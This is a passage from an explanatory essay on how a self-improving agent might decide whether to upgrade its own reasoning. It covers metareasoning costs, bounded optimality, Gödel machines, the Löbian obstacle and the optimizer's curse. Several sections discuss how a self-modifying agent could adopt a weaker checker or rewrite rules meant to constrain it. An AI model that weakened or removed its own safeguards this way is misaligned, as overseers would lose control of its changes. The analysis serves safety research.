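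The condition simplifies by treating D and d as fixed. If the expanded learner has accurate prior probabilities, it gives intervals little weight when they are improbable, so d shrinks along with p. Li and colleagues show that in their task expansion never lowers the expected score before the price is subtracted. Expansion is therefore worthwhile at a low enough price, even without any sign that the current hypotheses are inadequate. In episodes of 40 predictions, the reference policy expanded in 98 percent of the noise-only episodes at a price of 0.5, in 7 percent at a price of 4, and in none at a price of 16. An actual upgrade may lower the expected score even before the price is subtracted, for instance if the agent starts with poor prior probabilities for its new hypotheses.

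### Why evidence of a wrong model is not enough

Li and colleagues distinguish between how surprising an observation is, how strongly it counts against the current family of hypotheses, and the value of expanding that family. In a variant of the task with 16 possible labels, they compared errors of the same total size. A single large error was the most surprising observation, but the best response was to ignore it at every price. When an error recurred at one input, the best response was a patch. When errors at several inputs followed a common pattern, the best response was to expand the family.

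Even strong evidence of an interval may not justify the price, because a patch can explain the past errors equally well. What an interval adds is predictions for inputs that no patch covers. Suppose there are n such inputs, and each makes the patched learner lose g per prediction on average. Once the learner is nearly sure of the interval, expanding beats patching if

ngH > price of expanding − price of patching.

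One input near the top of the range that repeatedly gives the wrong label is enough to make an interval more probable than an exception. But with 20 predictions left, two such inputs justify using only about 4 nats more on expansion than on a patch, while five justify about 11. The number of errors matters mainly because it is evidence of how many inputs the interval rule would affect. Two such inputs justify about 3 extra nats if they are next to each other, but nearly 14 if they are at the ends of a run of five and the learner has never seen the three in between.

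Li and colleagues varied the number of interval rules from 16 to 120 while keeping their combined prior probability at 25 percent. With more rules, the learner needed more evidence before an interval became the likelier explanation, but the point at which it should expand its set of hypotheses hardly changed. The reference policy expanded a median of 13 to 17 steps before it gave the true interval more than half of the probability it gave to all intervals, counting only cases where both events occurred. An agent can therefore have good reason to spend computation on a family of hypotheses well before it knows which member is right.

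### When it pays to wait

Suppose a learner has seen 16 labels. A threshold at 4 fits all of them except two at input 15, which were both 0 instead of 1. The reference policy gives an interval rule a probability of 0.71 and an exception at 15 a probability of 0.21. The learner has never seen input 16, where the label should be 0 if an interval ended at 14 but 1 if 15 is an exception to the threshold.

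Now suppose that input 16 comes next, as a free look that doesn't count towards the score, and 30 scored predictions follow. At the usual prices, the expected totals are:

| Action | Expected score after prices |
|---|---|
| Stay | −15.62 |
| Expand | −13.32 |
| Patch input 15 | −12.86 |
| Wait | −12.53 |

Waiting is best, by 0.33. Expanding ranks only third, even though an interval is more than three times as probable as an exception. This is probably because every predictor will receive the label at 16 before scoring starts, and that input is then less likely to come up again, so the richer family has less of an advantage left.

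If the next input is 2 instead, with the same history, probabilities and prices, both explanations predict a 0. The label therefore can't affect the choice, so waiting has no value and the learner should expand at once.

The learner can value the label as it would the result of a single computation, and it should wait if that value exceeds the fee. In the example, the label is worth 0.43 and the fee is 0.1. Across a set of test histories and expansion prices, with an informative input next, waiting was best in 9.1 percent of cases at a fee of 0.1 and in none at a fee of 1.

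The learner cannot tell some hypotheses apart, however long it waits. For example, an interval that ends at 15 gives the same labels as a threshold with an exception at 16. In episodes with this kind of ambiguity, the reference policy expanded its set of hypotheses 22 percent of the time and usually used a patch instead.

### Deciding without the richer family

All of these calculations use the interval rules. The reference policy finds p by comparing how well thresholds and intervals fit the labels, and it finds D by comparing their predictions. A learner that has not yet acquired intervals can't make either comparison. It would need to carry out the reasoning it is deciding whether to acquire, much as Hibbard's agent would need faster hardware to find out exactly what it would conclude with faster hardware.

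Li and colleagues therefore built a second policy to measure how much of the decision a learner can make beforehand. This bounded reference policy uses only the threshold rules and simple counts. It tracks how many different inputs have appeared, how many gave labels that are improbable under the threshold rules, and whether those labels recurred at the same input. It also tracks whether the threshold seems to have moved and how many patches it has used. It has no information about whether a single interval would explain all the unexpected labels.

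They compared it with a simpler rule, an evidence trigger, which compares the best threshold rule with a predictor that counts the labels at each input. It expands the hypothesis set when the evidence against thresholds passes a cut-off. If a threshold rule is right, the chance that this evidence ever reaches 3 nats is at most 5 percent. The trigger therefore limits false alarms without using any information about intervals, but it does not account for the price or the horizon.

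The table shows how far each policy fell short of the full reference policy, in nats per episode. The last column averages over 120 combinations of prices and episode lengths.

| Policy | Loss at usual prices, 40 predictions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded reference policy | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Evidence trigger, cut-off tuned for each combination | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Evidence trigger, one fixed cut-off | 0.68 | 1.19 |
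| Never revise | 2.24 | 1.29 |

On average, the bounded policy recovered about four fifths of what a learner loses by never revising. The fixed-cut-off trigger did little better than never revising, because each cut-off suits only one amortized price.

The bounded policy's remaining losses came mostly from episodes with intervals, where it lost 1.48 nats at the usual prices. It tended to expand one step later than the full policy. It also expanded in 27 percent of the episodes with exceptions, versus 13 percent for the full policy, because it can't tell a short interval from one or two exceptions using counts alone. The loss was close to zero when the price of expansion was very low and peaked at about 0.6 nats at intermediate prices, where the decision depends most on the missing evidence.

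These figures are encouraging, but Li and colleagues derived the bounded policy from 200,000 simulated episodes of each length, for which they knew what the expanded learner would have scored. They could look up how much expansion had helped in episodes with the same counts. This record is like the one behind Hibbard's self-model, but it is far longer and comes from exactly the right distribution. A learner with ample experience of adding intervals therefore loses 0.24 nats by lacking them when it decides. A learner without that experience could make the same counts but wouldn't know what gain they implied.

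### Learning the decision from experience

Li and colleagues also trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to choose among staying, patching and expanding at every step. The exact predictors supplied the label probabilities, so the networks only had to choose actions. Some networks learned by imitating the reference policy, while others learned only from scores and penalties.

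The networks lost 0.04 to 0.09 nats per episode on average, less than the bounded policy did. One likely reason is that they could see the sequence of labels and not just the counts. To test whether the networks weighed the price correctly, Li and colleagues measured price sensitivity, which compares how strongly a decision responds to the price with how strongly it responds to the benefit. It is 1 for the reference policy and 0 for a learner that ignores the price. The networks scored 0.91 to 0.96, and their sensitivity to the horizon was also close to 1.

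So a learner can learn a good rule for expansion without working through all 7,352 cases. But these networks had experience of the richer family, because even those trained on scores alone learned from what expansion would have achieved in each practice episode. Their skill also depended partly on the training conditions. Their price sensitivity fell to between 0.43 and 0.58 at prices outside the training range.

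The networks learned the value of waiting less well. Li and colleagues compared histories in which the reference policy waits for an informative label with similar histories in which it acts at once. The reference policy's probability of waiting differs by 1 between the two kinds of history, but the networks' probability differed by only 0.10 to 0.22.

### Estimating the gain and pricing it

To decide whether to expand its set of hypotheses, the learner has to use the history to estimate the gain, then compare the gain over the remaining predictions with the price of expanding. Li and colleagues tested these two steps separately on 13 language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each prompt described the task and the four actions, then gave the observations, the prices, the number of predictions left and the next input.

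With only this information, the models' choices hardly depended on the history. In four versions of OLMo 3 Instruct, the probability of expanding differed by at most 0.01 between the four kinds of episode. The unexpected labels did affect the models' predictions, which had moved towards those of the interval rule at 53 to 65 percent of the points where the reference policy expands. But ten of the 13 models never favoured expanding where their predictions had moved. Two others favoured it about as often whether or not their predictions had moved, and one favoured it less often where they had.

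This doesn't mean that the models had learned the interval but didn't act on it. In a separate test, their predictions also changed at inputs well inside the interval, where an interval and a threshold give the same prediction. A learner that explained the errors by moving its threshold would respond similarly.

The prompt described the expanded predictor only as considering every kind of rule the game could produce, which may have given the models too little information. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a full description of the four kinds of episode and their probabilities. Most models then expanded more often, but they were no more likely to expand when the history came from an interval than when it came from a matching threshold. A further model, Qwen 3 8B, went from a 0.015 to a 0.712 probability of expanding even on histories that contained only noise.

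Other prompts stated the expected gain per prediction from expanding, as calculated by the reference policy, so a model only had to work out whether the gain was worth the price. In one example, the gain was 0.21 per prediction with 30 predictions left, or 6.3 in total, and the price was 4. Expanding was therefore better than staying, though a model still had to consider patching and waiting. All 13 models became more likely to expand as the stated gain rose. But in 11 of them, the decision barely depended on the price or the number of predictions left, and the other two expanded nearly every time.

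Longer reasoning largely fixed the pricing. When Qwen 3 8B was allowed to finish reasoning, its price sensitivity rose from 0.37 to 1.12 and its sensitivity to the horizon rose from −0.14 to 1.24. Two versions of OLMo 3 Think, which could write up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, reached price sensitivities of 0.99 and 0.85. This is a real improvement, although the task mostly requires one multiplication and a comparison.

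Reasoning helped much less with the estimate. Only Qwen 3 8B finished its reasoning when it had to work from the history alone, typically after about 14,000 tokens. Its average probability of expanding was 0.08 on interval histories and 0.04 on matching threshold histories. The reference policy expanded in 53 percent of the interval cases. Qwen's probability of expanding barely changed with the price.

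Li and colleagues gave the full description of the task only to models that answered without reasoning. Qwen 3 8B might have estimated the gain better if it had been told what the richer family contained and allowed to reason before answering. Related models with 32 billion parameters did no better when given only the history, but they too answered without long reasoning. The study didn't test the strongest models available in 2026, so it is better evidence of where such decisions can fail than of what language models in general can do.

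Other work suggests that language models may also misjudge the value of continuing to reason. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people and reasoning models on the same visual puzzles. On a given puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted roughly a quarter longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were roughly a quarter longer than their successful ones. Wang suggests that the models may keep predicting that further search will help, or that training may have rewarded long answers for their own sake.

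The pattern did not hold in a test of relational reasoning, where successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately. Each model tried each problem only once, so the results don't show whether any model would have done better or worse by stopping sooner. To find out, Wang proposes giving the same model randomly chosen limits on its reasoning and measuring how often it succeeds at each limit. That experiment would estimate the gain from more of the same reasoning, while Li and colleagues' task concerns the gain from a new kind of hypothesis.

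### Hypotheses that the agent cannot list

Li and colleagues' small task can show that the evidence for a richer family of hypotheses doesn't by itself determine the value of adopting it, because they could change the price or the horizon while leaving the history alone. They also solved two similar tasks with different kinds of rules, and the comparison between patching and expanding predicted the highest worthwhile price well in all three. But the task can't show how much a real upgrade would gain, because the learner knows the price and the horizon and is offered only one richer family, which always contains the truth.

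An older method deals with refinements that the agent can describe but has not yet worked out. In *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (2013, first published in 1993), Poh and Horvitz consider a host deciding whether to hold a party indoors or outdoors. The host's model distinguishes only rain from sun, but the host could refine it by dividing rain into downpours and drizzle. Outdoors is currently worth 0.62 on average and indoors 0.61. The host hasn't thought carefully about how good each location would be in a drizzle, but can say roughly what values further thought might produce, from 0.61 to 0.63 for outdoors and from 0.59 to 0.63 for indoors.

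The value of the refinement is then the expected value of the better location after further thought, minus 0.62. Poh and Horvitz print the answer as 0.3008, which can't be right, since neither location can be worth more than 0.63. Evaluating their integral gives about 0.0008. The refinement is worth almost nothing because the locations are so close in value that choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

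The method needs a probability distribution over what the refined model will recommend. Poh and Horvitz expect experienced analysts to supply it, since they often have strong intuitions about which refinements will help. The host, like the bounded policy, needs experience with similar refinements but doesn't need to carry out this one first.

Hypotheses that the agent can't describe are harder to value, though it may still have a name for them. *Partial Awareness* (2018) gives the example of someone who values a quantum computer more than a conventional one without knowing exactly how to define a quantum computer. Likewise, an agent could value a new method of analysis because earlier methods with a similar reputation had helped, but it would then be relying on its judgement of which methods are similar.

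*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's principle that when an agent expects to become aware of new possibilities, its present probabilities should equal the ones it expects to have afterwards. This resembles Skyrms's condition for trusting one's later beliefs. The principle rules out some inconsistent attitudes to an upgrade, but it doesn't determine how much the upgrade would improve decisions.

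An agent that gives no probability to anything outside its present hypotheses will see no reason to add to them. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models such an agent. It changes its hypotheses when it observes something that none of them can explain, but it never expects this to happen, so the possibility doesn't affect its choices. The paper's example is a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras for the money, and the resulting rise in their number forced the governor to reconsider.

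That correction came only because the governor's policy produced evidence against his beliefs. Halpern and colleagues contrast him with an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing the sun would not rise without it. The sun always rises, so the tribe never sees anything its beliefs can't explain. In Li and colleagues' task, the inputs arrive in the same way whatever the learner does, so evidence of an interval usually appears in time. An agent whose actions determine what it observes may never see the evidence it needs. The tribe could test its belief by skipping the ritual once, but under its current hypotheses that would be a disaster.

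## Can an agent check its estimate without an endless regress?

An agent can check its estimate of an upgrade's value, but it has to stop without having worked out whether that is the best point to stop. A check is worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the computation the check uses. Estimating that improvement also takes computation, the value of that computation would also have to be estimated, and so on without end.

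Suppose the agent that could spend 20 units on an upgrade for 200 problems considers new rates of 0.12 and 0.20 equally likely. The upgrade would lose 6.6 units at the lower rate and gain 28.9 at the higher one, an average gain of about 11, so the agent should upgrade. A test that revealed the rate beforehand would save 6.6 units half the time, so it is worth 3.3 units, and the agent should run it if it takes 1. But if working out the test's value takes another 3 units of computation, the calculation and the test together use more than they save, and the agent should have upgraded without considering a test. It could have found this out in advance only by a further calculation.

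The regress does little harm if each level of reasoning uses much less computation than the level below it. If each uses a tenth as much, all the higher levels together add only 11 percent to the computation used by the lowest. If each uses at least as much as the one below, the total grows without limit. The value of perfect information also limits checking. Under the agent's own model, nothing it could learn about the new rate is worth more than 3.3 units, so it should never spend more than that on all levels of checking combined.

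A further difficulty is that an upgrade may replace the part of the agent that does the checking. Suppose the agent will later consider ten more upgrades, five of which are harmful and would each lose it 5 units. Its present checker rejects 90 percent of harmful upgrades, while a faster new checker would reject only 70 percent. The agent's expected loss from harmful upgrades would then rise from 2.5 units to 7.5, so the new checker must save more than 5 units of computation to be worthwhile. The agent has to estimate the 70 percent figure with its present checker. If the estimate is too high, the agent may adopt the weaker checker, which would then evaluate every later upgrade, including any proposed replacement for itself.

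Researchers have tried to end the regress by fixing the amount of computation the top level uses, choosing the whole program in advance, or requiring a proof before each upgrade.

### Fixing the cost of the top level

Horvitz and Breese end the regress by assuming that working out when to stop always takes the same time, s. Their model leaves out the question of whether a different method of working it out would be better. With s at 0.01 seconds, this step subtracts only 0.0004 from a net value of 0.23 per problem. The reduction is so small because the agent just puts numbers into a formula.

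The top level may not be worth having if the constant s is larger. Suppose the agent's rate is 0.1, and delay costs 0.04 per second on half of its problems and 0.08 on the other half. An agent that works out the best thinking time for each problem averages 0.1275 per problem before subtracting the cost of s. An agent that always thinks for 5.11 seconds, the best single time for this mix, averages 0.0935. The difference is 0.034, and a second of delay costs 0.06 on average, so working out the time is worthwhile only if s is less than 0.57 seconds.

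The agent can check its estimate without a higher level of reasoning by trying both methods on a sample of problems and comparing the results. This is a good way to end the regress for computations the agent performs often, but it can't try out an upgrade it doesn't yet have.

An exact top level would take far more computation than a formula. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues worked out how much more for an agent that plans while the world keeps changing, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each step, the agent either follows its current plan or waits while its planner runs a little longer. The best choice depends on the state of the world and on how far the planner has got, so Lin and colleagues treat each combination of the two as a single state. Metareasoning then becomes a planning problem of the same type, but with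 many more states. For example, 50 states of the world and 1,000 stages of the planner make 50,000 combinations.

Lin and colleagues prove that solving this larger problem is at most polynomially harder than running the planner to the end. If the planner takes n steps, optimal metareasoning takes time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. They prove this by running the planner until it finishes, recording every stage it passes through, and solving the resulting problem by standard methods.

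The result rules out exponential growth, but the paper still calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". It takes appreciably more computation than the original planning problem, so the agent must decide how to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which starts the regress. The method in the proof also runs the planner to the end, which is too late to help the agent decide when to stop planning. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows in advance how each step of the planner will change the plan. This assumption is especially hard to satisfy for an upgrade, because the new reasoner has never run.

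Their practical method is myopic. At each step, the agent estimates how much one more round of planning would improve its plan. It bases the estimate on the planner's upper and lower bounds on the cost of reaching the goal, so it needs no training data. In simulations, the method did best where metareasoning could help most. Like Horvitz and Breese's constant, it ends the regress because the agent never considers whether a different way of estimating would be better.

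A fixed top level may become a poor fit as the rest of the agent improves. In *Position*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that the improvement processes of current self-improving agents are rigid, generalize badly across tasks, and scale poorly as the agents become more capable. They propose that agents should learn to evaluate and adapt their own learning processes, but they do not test this proposal. An agent that adapted its own learning process would need some way to judge each change, so the regress would return.

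### Choosing the whole program in advance

Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality avoids separate estimates for each level of reasoning, because it compares whole programs. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program l on machine M in environment E. A program l\* is bounded-optimal if

V(l\*, M, E) ≥ V(l, M, E) for every program l that M can run.

V already includes the loss from any time a program spends on metareasoning, at any level. Suppose one program takes a second to work out its thinking time in the earlier example. It averages 0.0675 per problem, while the program that always thinks for 5.11 seconds averages 0.0935. The second program is better, and we can tell this without separately estimating the value of the metareasoning.

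Some program can always meet this standard, at least when the machine has finitely many programs, because the definition compares only programs the machine can run. Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example.

But an upgrade can change which program is best. Suppose working out the thinking time takes 0.4 seconds. If thinking improves answers at a rate of 0.1, this is below the 0.57-second limit, so the agent should work it out. If an upgrade doubles that rate but doesn't speed up the metareasoning, the limit falls to 0.28 seconds. The agent should then switch to a fixed thinking time, now about 6 seconds. A program that was bounded-optimal on the old machine may therefore waste some of the benefit of the new one.

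Russell and Subramanian's weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, allows for some waste by giving the program a faster machine than its rivals. A program l meets it if there are constants r and n₀ such that

V(l, rM, Eₙ) ≥ V(l′, M, Eₙ) for every program l′ and every n > n₀,

where rM is a machine r times as fast as M, and Eₙ is an environment whose problems have complexity n. The same r must work however complex the problems become. A program is universally asymptotically bounded-optimal if it meets the standard whatever the deadlines or other effects of delay.

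This is a useful guarantee for a designer who wants to avoid programs that fall further and further behind. It is less useful for valuing upgrades, because many upgrades improve speed only by a constant factor. Doubling the rate was worth 0.24 per problem in Horvitz and Breese's model, but a program that wastes half of its machine's speed can still be asymptotically bounded-optimal, so under this standard it has no reason to replace itself.

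Both definitions also leave open who finds the program. When engineers design an agent, they search for a good program using their own time and computers rather than the agent's. An agent that upgrades itself has to do the search, which delays its other work. One could count the search as part of the initial program, so that the best initial program would be the one that performs best over its lifetime, including every change it makes to itself. This ends the regress for the agent, but only because someone else has already found that initial program. Bounded optimality is therefore a good standard for judging a self-upgrading agent from outside, but the agent can't use it as a procedure for choosing upgrades.

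### Requiring a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that does the designing itself and changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms about itself and the world:

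| Axioms | What they describe |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step of computation changes the machine's memory |
| Reward | The cost of each instruction and the rewards the machine can receive |
| Environment | How the world may respond to the machine's outputs |
| Uncertainty | The rules of arithmetic, probability and related mathematics |
| Initial state | The machine's starting contents, including its own program |
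| Utility | The total that the machine tries to maximize |

While the problem solver works, the proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of a target theorem:

utility of switching to the new program now > utility of continuing to search.

Utility here is the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life, minus a penalty for computation, including the search for proofs. If the searcher finds a proof in time to act on it, the machine runs the new program. The new program may rewrite everything except a small part reserved for the hardware, so it can also replace the proof searcher.

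The target theorem compares the change with everything that further search might find, as well as with leaving the program as it is. Suppose the machine has found a change worth 30 units, and installing it would end the search. Searching a little longer would lose 5 units but give the machine an even chance of finding a change worth 50. If it doesn't find one, it can still install the first change. Continuing is therefore worth ½ × 50 + ½ × 30 − 5 = 35 units, which is more than 30, so the machine should not switch yet.

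Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for its searcher to find an alternative. He concludes that the levels of metareasoning are "collapsed into one", because a proof about one change also covers its effects on all later changes. As with the earlier bounds, the machine only needs to know which option has the higher utility, not the exact utilities. For example, it may be able to prove that a subroutine twice as fast is worth the brief time needed to install it, without calculating the gain.

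However, the machine starts with a proof searcher that someone else chose. Schmidhuber's version gives each proof-finding method a fixed share of the time, with larger shares for shorter methods. A method of 20 binary instructions gets about one millionth of the time, so a proof that it could find in one second may take around 12 days. The searcher can replace itself with a faster one only after it has proved that the switch is worthwhile. Someone outside the machine therefore fixes its initial overhead, much as with Horvitz and Breese's constant.

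The guarantee also depends on this searcher. If the searcher is too slow to find an upgrade worth 1,000 units during the machine's life, switching to one worth 30 can still satisfy the target theorem. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the theorem applies to whichever initial searcher the designer chooses. The guarantee depends on the axioms as well. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine can validly prove that a harmful upgrade is the best available.

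A machine that accepts only upgrades it can prove useful must ignore some good ones, even with unlimited time. This follows from Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, if a computer can list them, leaves some true statements unprovable. A real machine must also ignore upgrades whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". He underestimates what people do without proof. Engineers often adopt a new method because it did well in trials, and the coding agents named after the Gödel machine accept changes to themselves based on test results.

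The demand for proof is a little less strict than it sounds, because the machine can prove statements about probabilities and add what it observes in its own memory to its list of theorems. It has to prove only that switching has the higher expected utility given its axioms and observations, not that the upgrade will succeed. But those axioms must then specify how to extrapolate from experience. In the earlier example of four processor doublings, a fifth was worthwhile under only one of two reasonable forecasts. A Gödel machine could approve the upgrade only if its axioms already favoured the more optimistic forecast.

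### Why an agent can't prove that its successor is sound

Relying on proof creates a deeper problem when the successor will also rely on proofs. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent with a safe default action. The agent takes a different action only if it has a proof, in some formal theory T, that the action is at least as good as the default. This precaution seems sensible, and the agent might want to create a successor that takes it too.

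To approve the successor, the agent must prove that the successor will do at least as well as its own default. It can't predict which actions the successor will take, but it knows that the successor will have a proof for each departure from the default. It therefore needs to be able to prove, for every relevant statement φ:

if the successor's theory proves φ, then φ is true.

Suppose the successor uses the same theory T. If φ is "0 = 1", the principle implies that T never proves a contradiction, so T would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can do so only if it is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem (1955), if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. An agent that accepted the principle for every φ could therefore prove that any action, even a harmful one, is at least as good as its default.

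If the agent instead uses the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent, it can't prove the principle, so it can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle affects Gödel machines too. A Gödel machine must prove that switching is better than continuing unchanged, but it can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they are, it could accept a proof of anything, so it might by luck adopt the best possible policy later. The machine therefore has trouble proving that any change is better than continuing unchanged.

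Their argument complicates Schmidhuber's example of a faster subroutine. If the subroutine belongs to the proof searcher, doubling its speed helps only if the searcher's proofs are trustworthy. Otherwise, the machine may reach a harmful rewrite sooner. But the obstacle doesn't rule out every target theorem. Schmidhuber also describes a machine that can get the highest possible reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but starts with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Without relying on any future proofs, the machine can prove that it should skip the set-up and start pressing, because no later discovery could do better.

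Simply letting the agent trust its successor would remove the obstacle, but it can also lead the agent to put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. The agent reasons that it can safely wait, because its successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Each successor reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button. An agent that can't prove its successor trustworthy doesn't have this problem, because it has to press the button itself.

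### Partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. T₀ is set theory, and each theory Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. But after seven such upgrades the agent is down to T₀ and can't approve another this way, so it has to use such upgrades sparingly.

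Fallenstein and Soares consider another approach more promising. It uses an infinite sequence of sound theories. An agent that reasons with one theory can trust the next, but only about statements that a computer can check for any given number of time steps, such as "up to time t, the system has not destroyed the world". Such an agent could approve upgrades indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares show how to put comparisons of total reward into this form if later rewards count for less and the agent can compute the reward at each step. They still regard a fully satisfactory solution as an open problem.

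Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a related principle of trust into HOL4, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The principle lets a user infer a statement from the fact that it is provable, but it requires assuming that a very large infinite set exists. This assumption goes beyond HOL4's ordinary logic, so the agent would have to accept it without a proof from its existing axioms.

The problem extends beyond agents that use set theory. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and proposes two weaker systems that avoid this. Agents with limited computing power also face the problem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents that can search only through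 proofs of limited length.

An agent that relies on estimates can avoid much of the difficulty. As with the successor that might trust a weak signal, it needs only enough confidence to make the upgrade worthwhile, not a proof. In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, an online call for help with research on agents that trust their successors, one contributor reports losing interest in the Löbian approach because results based on probability may be strong enough. That seems reasonable for deciding whether to upgrade, but probabilities don't remove the difficulty entirely. Fallenstein and Soares note that one system designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

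### Is there an introspection threshold?

An agent might instead check an upgrade by simulating itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that this ability separates agents that can keep improving themselves from agents that can't. They build on the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build ones at least as complex as themselves. They propose an equivalent "introspection threshold" for self-improvement.

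Zhang and colleagues' construction uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain a complete copy of its own code and compute with it. Their program reads its own code, simulates it for at most N steps, scores the simulation, and outputs a modified successor that does the same. The step limit ensures that each check ends. It also avoids an obstacle posed by Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program meets a given standard of performance if some programs meet it and others don't.

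But a limited simulation may provide very little information. If the program follows the order Zhang and colleagues give, the simulated copy also begins by simulating itself for N steps. Recording N steps of a simulation takes more than N steps, so the record ends before the copy has scored anything. The program also faces the same difficulty as Hibbard's agent, because simulating its work on later problems would take at least as long as doing the work. The simulation would also have to cover enough of those problems for the upgrade's benefits to outweigh the resources it uses.

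Zhang and colleagues claim to prove that such a program can eventually turn itself into any other program. Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that tries all possible strings in order. The result, if it held, would show what the program can reach, not whether it improves along the way. The proof also has a gap. Under their definition, a program's current evaluator and modifier determine its successor, so each program follows a single path. A program whose modifier always returns the code unchanged fits this definition but never becomes anything else. The proof works only if someone can first replace the modifier.

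Zhang and colleagues also argue that this kind of self-description is necessary for complete self-modification, the ability to write any content into any part of one's own code. The argument assumes that the system gets no part of its code from outside and computes every change itself. Many coding agents fail the first condition because they read their own source files through an operating system. Zhang and colleagues reply that such agents are not fully autonomous, but this makes the threshold partly a matter of definition. An agent may also improve for a long time without being able to rewrite every part of itself. The claim that sustained improvement requires complete self-description therefore remains a conjecture, as Zhang and colleagues call it. They add that meeting this condition would not guarantee better performance.

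Zhang and colleagues connect the construction with the Gödel machine by replacing the evaluator with a proof checker and the modifier with a proof searcher. This version has Schmidhuber's guarantee, but it also relies on his assumption that the axioms are consistent. Zhang and colleagues say elsewhere that their approach avoids the Löbian obstacle by requiring only approximate trust over a limited number of steps. That claim applies to the version with an ordinary evaluator, which lacks Schmidhuber's guarantee.

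The evidence on whether language models have special access to their own workings is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on records of that behaviour, and others that found no such access. They conclude that current models have at most fragments of the required ability, but acknowledge that their theorems don't establish this.

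The advice about safeguards is sounder than the theorem behind it. If a program can rewrite all of its own code, no rule in that code is certain to survive, so a permanent rule needs something outside the program to enforce it. The same is true of the checker that evaluates upgrades. If it runs on a separate machine that the agent can't alter, an upgrade can't weaken it, and the computation it uses can be measured as it runs. But it can't improve along with the agent, which may eventually propose upgrades that the checker is too limited to evaluate.

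## Why do selected upgrades look better than they are?

An agent that compares several upgrades and picks the one with the highest estimated value should expect that upgrade to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. Every estimate contains some error, and the upgrade with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the shortfall can be substantial. The coding agents described earlier have this problem because they choose among versions of themselves by test score.

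Suppose three upgrades are each worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an agent that picks the upgrade with the highest estimate expects to gain 0.85 on average but gains nothing. With more options, a large overestimate is more likely. A textbook passage in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average disappointment with 30 options at about twice the standard deviation of the errors.

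The effect is smaller when one option is much better than the others, because the choice then depends less on luck. The 2006 paper understated how much of the effect remains in such cases, and *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best option 73 percent of the time and overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 originally reported. If they are two standard deviations apart, the agent picks the best option 92 percent of the time and still overestimates the value of its choice by 0.21 on average.

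The error does harm when the agent compares the highest estimate with the resources the upgrade would require, but not when it has to adopt one of the upgrades and all the estimates are equally uncertain, because the upgrade with the highest estimate is still the best guess. Companies that test changes to their products face the same problem. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experiments companies select for launch often have upwardly biased estimates and invalid confidence intervals.

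### Correcting the estimates with a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes how valuable such options usually are, and to choose by the result. If the true values have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of s, the errors have a standard deviation of e, and both follow a normal distribution, the agent's corrected estimate is

μ + h² × (estimate − μ), where h² = s² / (s² + e²).

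The posterior mean is the average true value of all options that would produce a given estimate. Replacing each estimate with its posterior mean is called shrinkage because it moves every estimate towards the prior mean.

Choosing the upgrade with the highest estimate does not introduce an upward bias if the estimates are calibrated posterior means. If the agent collected every case in which an upgrade had a posterior mean of 2, the true values in those cases would average 2. This holds whatever the other upgrades' estimates were, so it also holds for the cases in which 2 was the highest estimate.

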